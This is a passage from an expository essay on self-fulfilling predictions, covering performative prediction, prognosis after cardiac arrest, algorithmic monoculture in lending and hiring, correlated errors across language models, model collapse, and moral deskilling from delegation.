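*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of predictions that influence the outcomes they aim to predict, which it calls performative. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces that distribution with D(θ), the distribution of people's details and outcomes that results when an institution acts on a model with parameters θ. In the lender's case, θ is the forecast *p*, and D(*p*) is a population in which a share of 0.06 + 0.4*p* defaults.

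A loss function ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the model does on one case *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data produced by using it, so that retraining returns the same model. One can test for stability by comparing models on that fixed data. Testing for optimality is much harder, because the data changes with the model and nobody can see what data a model would produce without using it.

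The lender's 10% forecast is stable but not optimal. Let the loss be the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. At a forecast of 10%, the average loss is 0.09. If the lender forecast 0% and charged accordingly, 6% of borrowers would default and the average loss would be 0.06. The 0% forecast is badly calibrated, since some borrowers still default, but its average loss is smaller because fewer of them do.

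Minimising performative risk helps borrowers here, but it can also hurt people. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a case in which a model's forecasts push two groups' outcomes further apart. Suppose that without any model 60% of one group and 40% of the other would default, and that a forecast moves each group's rate further from 50% by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%. By their formulas, the stable model forecasts 62.5% and 37.5%, which become the actual rates. The optimal model forecasts 66.7% and 33.3%, which produces actual rates of 63.3% and 36.7%. It exaggerates the difference because outcomes become easier to predict as the groups move apart. An institution that rewards its analysts only for accuracy would therefore reward them for pushing the groups apart.

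Retraining reaches a stable model if the model's effect on the data is weak enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, and the symbols mean the following:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance *d* apart, the distributions they produce are at most ε*d* apart. The measure of distance between distributions is how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
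- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. With a large β, a small change in the data can call for a large correction.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. With a large γ, the data single out the best model sharply, so a small change in the data cannot move it far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, and the lender's ε is 0.4, so the distance shrinks to 40% of its previous size each time, as in the table.

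If the effect is too strong, retraining may never settle. With a default rate of 0.06 + 1.2*p*, an initial forecast of 20% would lead to 30%, then 42%, then 56%. Self-defeating forecasts can swing back and forth instead. If drivers avoid a road whenever an app predicts a jam and crowd onto it whenever the app predicts none, an app retrained on yesterday's traffic will be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail if any one of their assumptions does not hold.

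Convergence does not make the stable model a good one. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ, but for the lender the theorem guarantees only that the two forecasts differ by at most 40 percentage points. Which model is optimal also depends on the loss, and would change if the loss counted the borrowers' hardship or the lender's profit.

### What past data cannot show

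Before adopting risk-based prices, the lender would normally test the model on old loans. Suppose all 40,000 of its hand-approved loans carried the same interest rate. The records can show how defaults vary with income, but not how they vary with price. They would look the same whether price had no effect or the effect in the example, and 40,000 more loans at that rate would not help.

*Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves a general version of this. It distinguishes historical risk, a model's error when nobody acts on its forecasts, from deployment risk, its error when people do. In the paper's simplest model, the next outcome is a baseline plus some coefficient times the action that the forecast triggers, plus noise. If nobody took that action in the past, every value of the coefficient fits the records equally well, but the deployment risk depends on that value. No method that uses only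 such records can therefore estimate deployment risk in every case. The deliberate simplicity of the model does not weaken the result, because a method that worked in general would have to work there too.

Testing on past data can also lead people to choose the wrong model. Schmitt mainly studies financial markets, where trading on a forecast tends to move the price against it. He compares a model that follows a signal fully with a cautious one that responds a quarter as strongly. The first does better on past data, but it becomes the worse of the two once enough money trades on the forecasts, because its larger trades move the price more.

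Tests on old data are still useful. Schmitt also proves that the gap between the two risks is small if the actions barely affect the outcome. This condition clearly holds for a weather forecast, but not for a loan price that changes whether people can afford their repayments.

### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Doctors face a more serious version of the problem with patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. They estimate the chance of recovery from reflexes, brain activity, scans and blood tests. If the forecast is poor, doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the forecast has come true. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase*, a hospital study, reports on 69 patients whose treatment ended because of such a forecast between 2022 and 2026. Of these, 68 died in hospital and the other was transferred. The deaths are almost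 no evidence of how many of the 69 would have woken up if treatment had continued.

The decision to withdraw treatment may still have been right. It can spare a patient years without awareness, and everyone involved may understand what it will lead to. Mertens (2024), in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, as when a patient who would have died in a month dies today. Doctors usually cannot tell afterwards which has happened, so they cannot learn from their mistakes. Mertens also describes monitors that use a patient's brain activity to classify the prognosis automatically as good, poor or uncertain. Staff, and sometimes the family, may see the result before a neurologist has explained it.

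Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate the missing outcomes by asking experts. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one centre in Pittsburgh, 1,431 died and it was unclear whether they could have recovered. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and the other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each case and independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

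In 913 cases, or 63.8%, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because one expert's estimate of 1% was enough for a case to count. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 15.9% of cases, and at least one put it at 10% or more in 14.2%. The typical estimate was below 1%. The experts also knew that the patients had died, and their sense of who recovers comes partly from hospitals that withdraw treatment. Elmer and colleagues therefore establish that many of these deaths were less certain than they appear in the records, but not how many patients would have lived.

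Patients who stay on life support provide better evidence. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after their arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Some single warning signs had been misleading. Of the 29 tested patients who later did well, 5 had lacked both pupil and corneal reflexes within the first week. But no patient with two or more unfavourable signs within two weeks had a good outcome.

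This is reassuring about careful prognosis, although the numbers are small. The study included at most 33 recoveries, so finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The doctors also knew the test results and might have treated some patients less intensively as a result. The study excluded patients whose treatment ended early. Goetze and colleagues found that the excluded patients' test results looked like those of the patients who did badly, which makes it less likely that self-fulfilment explains the pattern.

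The two studies are compatible, because combining several tests after a wait differs from deciding early. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours, but in Pittsburgh a quarter of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis took place within 37 hours of the arrest.

A fixed rule can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hospital that offers a machine that does the work of the lungs only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that, they stop getting the treatment and their survival may fall further. If the machines later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would have no cases to learn this from.

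### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often adopt a prediction model because it was accurate in tests, and then monitor whether it stays accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) shows that a model can pass these checks even though using it shortens patients' lives. In the paper's example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everybody with a certain end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and decides to treat only patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast, but their tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

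The table uses invented numbers for 100 patients with each type of tumour to show what happens to the model's accuracy. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. This is a common measure of how well a model separates the two groups.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Accuracy measure |
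|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those with a good forecast | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The model looks better even though twenty more patients die. Its use has made the survivors and the dead more different, so it separates the two groups more sharply.

Predictions can also make themselves false. If a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors prescribe drugs that prevent it, many of the forecasts will turn out wrong. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which combinations are harmful in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the example is enough to refute the assumption that a model which stays accurate must be safe. They also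 note that monitoring plans from American and European drug regulators seem to rely mostly on predictive performance.

Calibration gives more warning, because the hospital's model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived after the change. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both on the old data and after the hospital starts using it cannot have improved treatment. Either it changed nobody's treatment, or it changed treatment only where the treatment made no difference. Staying calibrated is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to change outcomes. But analysts can easily lose this warning if they call the gap drift and refit the model. It will then forecast 20% and be calibrated again, just as the lender's model was at 10%.

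### How to detect the effect

The most direct method is to vary the forecast's consequences at random. Among borrowers with a 10% forecast, the lender could charge a random half as if their forecast were 5% and the rest as if it were 15%. If the example's formula is right, 8% of the first group and 12% of the second will default. A ten-point difference in the forecast used to set the price would then have produced a four-point difference in defaults, which matches the formula's 0.4. The lender would need about 900 borrowers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the 5% price with the current one would avoid overcharging anybody, but the difference in defaults would be only two points, so the lender would need about 3,200 borrowers in each group.

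Schmitt proves that random variation of this kind is enough to estimate deployment risk when the effect is linear, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases. The linear assumption matters when the lender wants to predict outcomes outside the range it tested. Borrowers might cope with small price increases but default in large numbers once payments exceed what they have left each month.

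If the concern is the score as a whole, an institution can withhold it from some of the people who would use it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give a random selection of doctors access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients, without taking the model's accuracy into account. Assigning whole practices or departments makes sense because a doctor cannot forget what the model taught them with one patient when treating the next. Comparing patients before and after a hospital adopts a model is a weaker method, since other treatments may have changed at the same time.

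No ethics committee would let researchers withdraw life support at random, so studies of coma have to rely on places and periods in which doctors keep treating, and they face the same difficulties as Goetze and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. This would stop a model from learning that everyone whose treatment ended was beyond help. But the patients who remain in the data are those whose doctors or families chose to continue treatment despite a poor forecast, and these patients may have differed in other ways.

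The third method is to use a causal model, which estimates what would happen to a patient with the treatment and what would happen without it, rather than simply what will happen. The hospital with the radiotherapy policy would have seen that patients with fast-growing tumours had the most to gain. Such models need either large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and it is hard to verify that records are that complete.

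*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) applies the same idea to the decision to use a model at all. It points out that the theory of performative prediction compares models in use only with one another, never with having no model, so it cannot define the effect of introducing one. An institution could instead forecast what would happen if it did not act on forecasts. A lender that did this would forecast 6% defaults at its lowest price, charge a higher price to cover that risk, and see 8.4% default. An ordinary accuracy report would list the difference as an error, but it is the effect of the higher price, which the lender would want to know.

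Schools in Wisconsin used scores without any of these checks. From 2012 to 2023 the state's education department calculated a dropout risk for every pupil in grades 6 to 9, using more than 40 details about each. The department said the predictions "can lead to critical interventions that prevent students from actually dropping out". But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received.

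The department could not have judged from the scores' accuracy whether they were useful. If teachers had helped the pupils with high risk scores and those pupils had graduated, the forecasts would have looked less accurate. If teachers had instead expected less of those pupils, the reverse of the 1968 experiment, the forecasts might have looked more accurate. If teachers already knew who was struggling, or had no extra help to give, the scores could have been very accurate and still made little difference. The department could have told these cases apart by first giving the scores to a random selection of schools and comparing their graduation rates with those of the other schools.

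## What fixed categories and shared models leave out

An institution that gives its scores to only some schools, or lends to some of the people it would normally refuse, sees outcomes it would otherwise miss. But it can sort those outcomes only by the details it records. Joan's lender records how long she has been in her job but not why she left the last one, so it could lend to many people it would normally refuse and still not discover its mistake about carers.

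### What has no column

Suppose that 1,000 applicants have the same recorded details as Joan. Of these, 400 left work to care for a relative, and 380 of them would repay. The other 600 stopped work for other reasons, and 350 of them would repay. In total 730 would repay, so a score of 0.73 is exactly right for the group as the lender records it. If the lender approved all 1,000 as a test, the analysts would see 73% repay and conclude that the refusals had been sound. Yet 95% of the carers would repay. If the lender earns $900 on each repaid loan and loses $3,600 on each default, lending only to the carers would earn $270,000. The analysts cannot discover this, however many outcomes they collect, until the lender records why applicants stopped work.

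Joan could explain her year away in a letter, and the call-centre worker might scan it and attach it to her file. But the formula has no input for the letter, so her explanation would not affect the result.

Every form leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm, but the lender's routine gives it no way to learn which ones matter. It could find out inexpensively by telephoning fifty borrowers who had repaid despite low scores and asking what had happened, without offering a list of answers. If a dozen mentioned a sick parent, the analysts would know which column to try adding to their data.

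A category can also stop fitting the people in it because people change in response to how others classify them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called "looping effects". People may hear which category they are in, or notice that doctors and officials treat them differently because of it. They may then conform to the category or resist it, and the experts' description goes out of date. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists revived the diagnosis around 1970, a patient typically had two or three personalities, but Hacking reported that the average had risen to seventeen within a decade.

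At the lender, carers who learn that gaps count against them might start describing the year as self-employment. The same column would then record something different. But looping can also correct a category. Autistic people have helped to change how psychiatrists describe autism by writing about their own lives. They could do this because they knew the category and could argue with the people who used it, whereas Joan doesn't know which group of applicants the formula compared her with.

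The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes two ways of wronging people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of a harm or explain it to others because their society lacks a concept for it, as with sexual harassment before the term existed. Symons and Alvarado (2022) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* that opaque software can cause both.

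Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with an exemplary record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his score from COMPAS, the software in the Loomis case. The software's maker keeps the weights secret, but Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one question had probably raised his risk score. He convinced his supervisor, who wrote to urge the officials responsible to reassess the score, but nothing changed.

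Symons and Alvarado see hermeneutical injustice in Rodriguez's struggle to understand what had happened to him. That stretches Fricker's idea, because Rodriguez had the concept of a mistake and lacked only the formula, which the company could have disclosed. Their charge of testimonial injustice is more convincing, because the supervisor knew Rodriguez, yet the supervisor's word counted for less than a number that nobody at the hearing could explain.

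Symons and Alvarado also imagine a university dean who lets an art historian leave because commercial software rates her contribution as negligible. The head of her department objects that the software relies on citations, which matter little in art history, and overlooks exhibition catalogues, which matter a lot. Symons and Alvarado accept that if the software really were the better judge, the dean would do the department head no injustice by following it. Their complaint therefore depends on how accurate the software is, which the department head can't find out because its methods are secret.

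### Whether people can still dispute a score

In a 2013 essay, the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns describe government by correlation, which they call algorithmic governmentality. Under this system, computers collect traces of behaviour without any hypothesis, find patterns in them, and adjust what each person sees, pays or may do. No one announces a rule that people could break, or asks them to explain themselves. Rouvroy argues that this removes the occasions on which people could dispute how an institution treats them.

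The preference for results over reasons is much older than computers. In *Algorithmic Divination*, Lazaro (2023) finds it in Cicero's dialogue on divination, where Quintus defends omens by citing centuries of recorded signs and outcomes, whether or not anyone can explain the connection. Joan could rebut a claim that she had missed a payment, but not the observation that people with her details default more often, because it isn't about anything she did.

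People have nevertheless disputed scores and won. Houston's teachers secured a settlement, and the woman SCHUFA had scored won her case in the EU's highest court. In August 2020, after the pandemic had stopped exams, England's exam regulator used a formula that lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and the government abandoned the formula within days. Rodriguez won parole in 2017, although the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that he had to argue for release despite his score because nobody would correct it.

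In all these cases people knew that a score existed and that it had put them at a disadvantage. Many also had something to compare it with, such as a teacher's estimate or another prisoner's answers. Rouvroy's thesis fits better where people don't know they have been scored. Ali and colleagues (2019) bought job advertisements on Facebook and specified the same audience for each. The platform showed advertisements for lumber work to an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. A woman who never saw the lumber advertisement had no visible decision to dispute, although researchers could expose the pattern by experiment. Rouvroy is wrong that government by correlation removes dispute altogether, but it can leave disputes to outsiders such as researchers.

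### Ten lenders and one model

A person whom one lender misjudges can try another, but this helps only if the second lender doesn't make the same mistake. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten refuse the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in ten. If only half of each lender's wrongful refusals come from a fault common to all ten models, all ten will still refuse about 5% of good applicants.

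Researchers call this sharing algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with fields planted with a single crop. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one firm usually doesn't wrong the applicant, since a private firm may choose badly or on a whim if it doesn't discriminate. The same arbitrary rule becomes morally objectionable when many firms apply it, because it then shuts a person out of a large part of economic life for no good reason. Greater accuracy would not fix this, since a model could make fewer mistakes than any underwriter and still make all of them about the same people. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions, so that different firms make mistakes about different people.

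Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that this worry about exclusion tacitly assumes that the number of places can grow. If every firm accepts everyone above a fixed score, firms with different models will together accept more people, but only because they fill more places. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be out of work whether or not the firms share a ranking. Separate rankings change who those ten are and can exclude someone whom every firm ranks second, if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single ranking makes discrimination easier to find and remove.

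They extend the argument to lending, reasoning that creditors have only so much money. That doesn't fit Joan's lender well, because its threshold comes from the cost of a default. It wouldn't lend to someone at 0.73 just because it had money left over. The ten-lender sum is therefore a better guide to credit than to jobs.

But the calculation also leaves out the applicants who would not repay. If each of the ten lenders independently approves 10% of them by mistake, 65% will get a loan from at least one lender, compared with 10% under a shared model. Lenders who lost money this way would raise their thresholds, and some applicants who would repay would again go without a loan.

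The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each position had a model that recommended some applicants, and employers seldom considered the rest. Because pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, one poor performance could count against them with several employers.

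Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and if ten decisions at that rate were independent, about one applicant in 6,000 would get no recommendation. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for that variation and still found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

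Bommasani and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants ignored by every employer was about what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues take this as a sign that central screening causes the excess they found. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Careful employers deciding separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidate. The excess therefore shows that decisions were correlated, but not that they were mistaken.

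Applying for more positions would have helped most of these people. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and even the least successful applicant would have been recommended by 52. When they simulated people applying more widely to the kinds of position that similar applicants had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

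The same records show how the choice of categories can hide a disparity. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators start to suspect discrimination when it falls below 0.80. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that standard for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

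### When a better algorithm leads to worse decisions

Monoculture can also harm the firms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that two firms can make worse hires by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. In their model, each firm hires one person from the same pool. Every applicant has a true value, but the firms see only error-prone rankings. A firm can rely on its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

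The theorem requires two conditions:

- *Preference for the first position.* When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is worth more on average than the second choice in the same ranking. The firm that hires second therefore does better with a fresh opinion than by working down its rival's list.
- *Preference for weaker competition.* The firm that hires second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have left somebody good.

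If both conditions hold, then no matter how accurate the staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would buy regardless of what the other did. Yet the two firms would hire better people in total if neither bought it.

Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0. The staff's chance of producing a given ranking is multiplied by 0.5 for each pair of applicants in the wrong order, and the algorithm's by 0.46. The staff therefore put the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

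| How the firm ranks applicants | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| With its own staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| With the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each averages 1.236, compared with 1.241 when both rely on their own staff. The algorithm improves the first hire, but the second firm gets no new information and must take the next name on a list that may be wrong.

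The loss in this example is less than half of one per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on such losses in a hiring market and concludes that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a vendor could combine many different models into one. In their simulations, firms that shared a combined model hired better people than firms that each used a separate model.

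They consider the loss of exploration perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In the earlier example, 85% of a group would repay, but only seven of the first ten borrowers did. If ten lenders share the same ten records, there is an 18% chance that seven or fewer borrowers repay and nobody lends to the group again. If each lender has its own ten records, the chance that all ten lenders get such a bad start is about one in 28 million, and any lender that keeps lending will produce evidence that the others were wrong.

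Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this. When everyone picks what looks best so far, separate groups are more likely between them to identify the better option in the long run than one group that shares all its information. If the lenders pooled their records, a single model with all 100 loans would underrate the group only about 7% of the time, but when it did, no other lender could find out. In practice some exploration happens anyway, because platforms run experiments and not everyone follows recommendations.

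### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Lenders that buy language models from different companies may still end up with a monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard the rate was 60%, where random choice would give 33%. On another it was 42%, against 13%. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

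Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. Monoculture had some advantages in a second simulation, where each firm had one job to fill. Successful applicants were more likely to get a job they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one also only doubled a person's chances, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. The smaller increase would benefit people with little time to apply.

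Models can agree on wrong answers even if their training differs. A well-written wrong option can attract all of them, and a mistake in the answer key makes all good models look wrong in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked the answer key for 15 models that estimated quantities. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with less weight on extreme cases, and removing questions with doubtful answers made little difference. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for how strongly each wrong answer attracted other models, then chose groups of five models whose texts differed most in structure. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, so diversity between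 models helps, but not very much.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the questions in one test, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a calculation that already allowed for correlated errors. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those questions right.

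Such errors are hard to find by asking another model. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 questions about the features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, so an editor who checked one model's answers to those questions against the other three would have found no disagreement.

The evidence about open-ended writing is weaker. An earlier paper described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models that all write alike, with metaphors about time as its main example. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that these metaphors did not form the two clusters that paper reported. The earlier paper also compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which makes any set of answers to one prompt look alike. Some similarity remained under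 a fairer comparison, and different prompting reliably increased variety. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

### Text that comes from earlier text

Language models now write a growing share of the text available to train new ones. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested where this might lead. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained its successor on the text it produced, and repeated the process. Each generation was worse than the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the last models wrote repetitive nonsense.

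Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one of 100 notes about loan applicants is about caring for a relative, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 100 new notes. The probability that none of the new notes is about caring is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none is, a model trained only on those notes will never write about it. If the subject survives, it could still disappear in a later round. Its expected share stays at 1% throughout, so in the long run it has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the subject of every note.

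The result depends on discarding the old notes. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's text to the original data instead of replacing that data. They proved for a simple linear model that the error then stays below a fixed limit, whereas with replacement it grows with every generation. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. Shumailov and colleagues had also found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original data. Since developers can keep their archives, a complete collapse is unlikely. But an archive contains only what people have already written, so if reasons for leaving work change over the next decade, and by then most applicants have a model write their notes, the old notes will not contain the new reasons.

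*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) extends the feedback loop to people's beliefs. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to them with apparent authority, and then learn from what those people write next. In simulations, this process could make a group confident in a false belief. Qiu and colleagues also found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of concepts in real ChatGPT conversations after OpenAI released new versions. The timing fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and people may type less varied things to a chatbot without holding less varied beliefs.

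Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) show how knowledge could decline even if the AI's advice is good. In their model, a sound decision requires both general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the person's own situation, and each makes the other more useful. People who work something out for themselves learn about their own case and add a little to general knowledge. An AI that gives accurate personal advice saves them the effort, so they add less to general knowledge, while older knowledge gradually goes out of date. If the advice is accurate enough, and people cut their effort sharply in response, general knowledge eventually falls to nothing. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, though better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

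The conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, but two of them are open to doubt. Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort responds across a whole society, so the model cannot show whether any real society is near the tipping point. The model also assumes that general knowledge comes from human effort and that AI supplies only advice about particular cases.

### Science, news feeds and the danger of assuming closure

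Narrowing can be studied in research because scientists leave a record of what they study. Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science articles in a Nature paper and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about 5% less ground as a whole, and scientists engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards problems with plenty of data. This resembles a lender that keeps lending to the groups it knows best.

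The comparison was observational, so scientists in crowded, data-rich fields may simply have adopted AI first. A 5% contraction in a statistical measure of topics is small, and much of the AI in those papers was machine learning that predates chatbots. The finding is evidence of narrowing, but it doesn't show that the neglected topics have become harder to return to.

There is reason to be cautious about the claim that recommendation algorithms trap users among opinions they already hold, which many people have taken as obvious since Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in 2011. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, point out that the claim requires three things to be true: what people click on must change what the system shows them, what they see must change what they think, and what they think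 must change what they click on. They found some evidence for each link, but the effects were often small and depended on the setting, and researchers had measured them too differently for anyone to join the links into a complete loop.

Partisans also see more of the other side than the theory suggests. According to one study that Stray and colleagues cite, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo News to read the New York Times in the same month. In an experiment during the 2020 American election, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by roughly a third in the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. Three months later, they found no measurable change in polarisation. Average effects can still hide large ones in a few people, and three months may be too short. But one-sided feeds are only one of the three links needed to conclude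 that people's minds are closed. Similarly, research on language models has documented correlated errors well, but not their effect on what people believe.

Recent mathematics is evidence that a model trained on past writing can do more than repeat it, and can even contradict the prevailing view. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of a matrix, although a polynomial number is enough for the similar-looking determinant. In October, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI published an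 AI-generated method for multiplying whole numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note on the method that month that *n* log *n* was widely believed to be the best possible.

Both results also count against the assumption in Acemoglu and his co-authors' model that general knowledge comes only from human effort. But mathematics has an unusual safeguard in programs such as Lean, which check every step of an argument regardless of how many people believe the conclusion. Aaronson notes that both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean. A surprising proof can therefore overturn the consensus within days. No program can check the claim that carers are bad borrowers, so somebody has to ask applicants why they left work, lend to some of them, and wait two years to see whether they repay.

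## Whether delegation wears down moral skill

Asking applicants why they left work helps only if somebody can tell which answers matter. The lender's underwriters made that judgement every day until the software began sending refusals by itself. People who stop making moral judgements may lose the ability to make them, which is called moral deskilling. If this happens, the harm from delegating grows over time, because the institution has fewer and fewer people who can notice what its formula leaves out.

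### The argument from practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor made the argument about soldiers, and later extended it to social media and social robots. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, reasons in roughly four steps:

1. People acquire moral skill by practising it, at first under the guidance of someone who already has it. A person learns honesty by telling the truth in many situations, until they can see whom to tell, when and how much.
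2. Practice requires occasions on which a person has to judge.
3. Automation removes those occasions, or leaves so little time for them that hardly any judging goes on.
4. Without practice, experienced people lose the skill and newcomers never acquire it.

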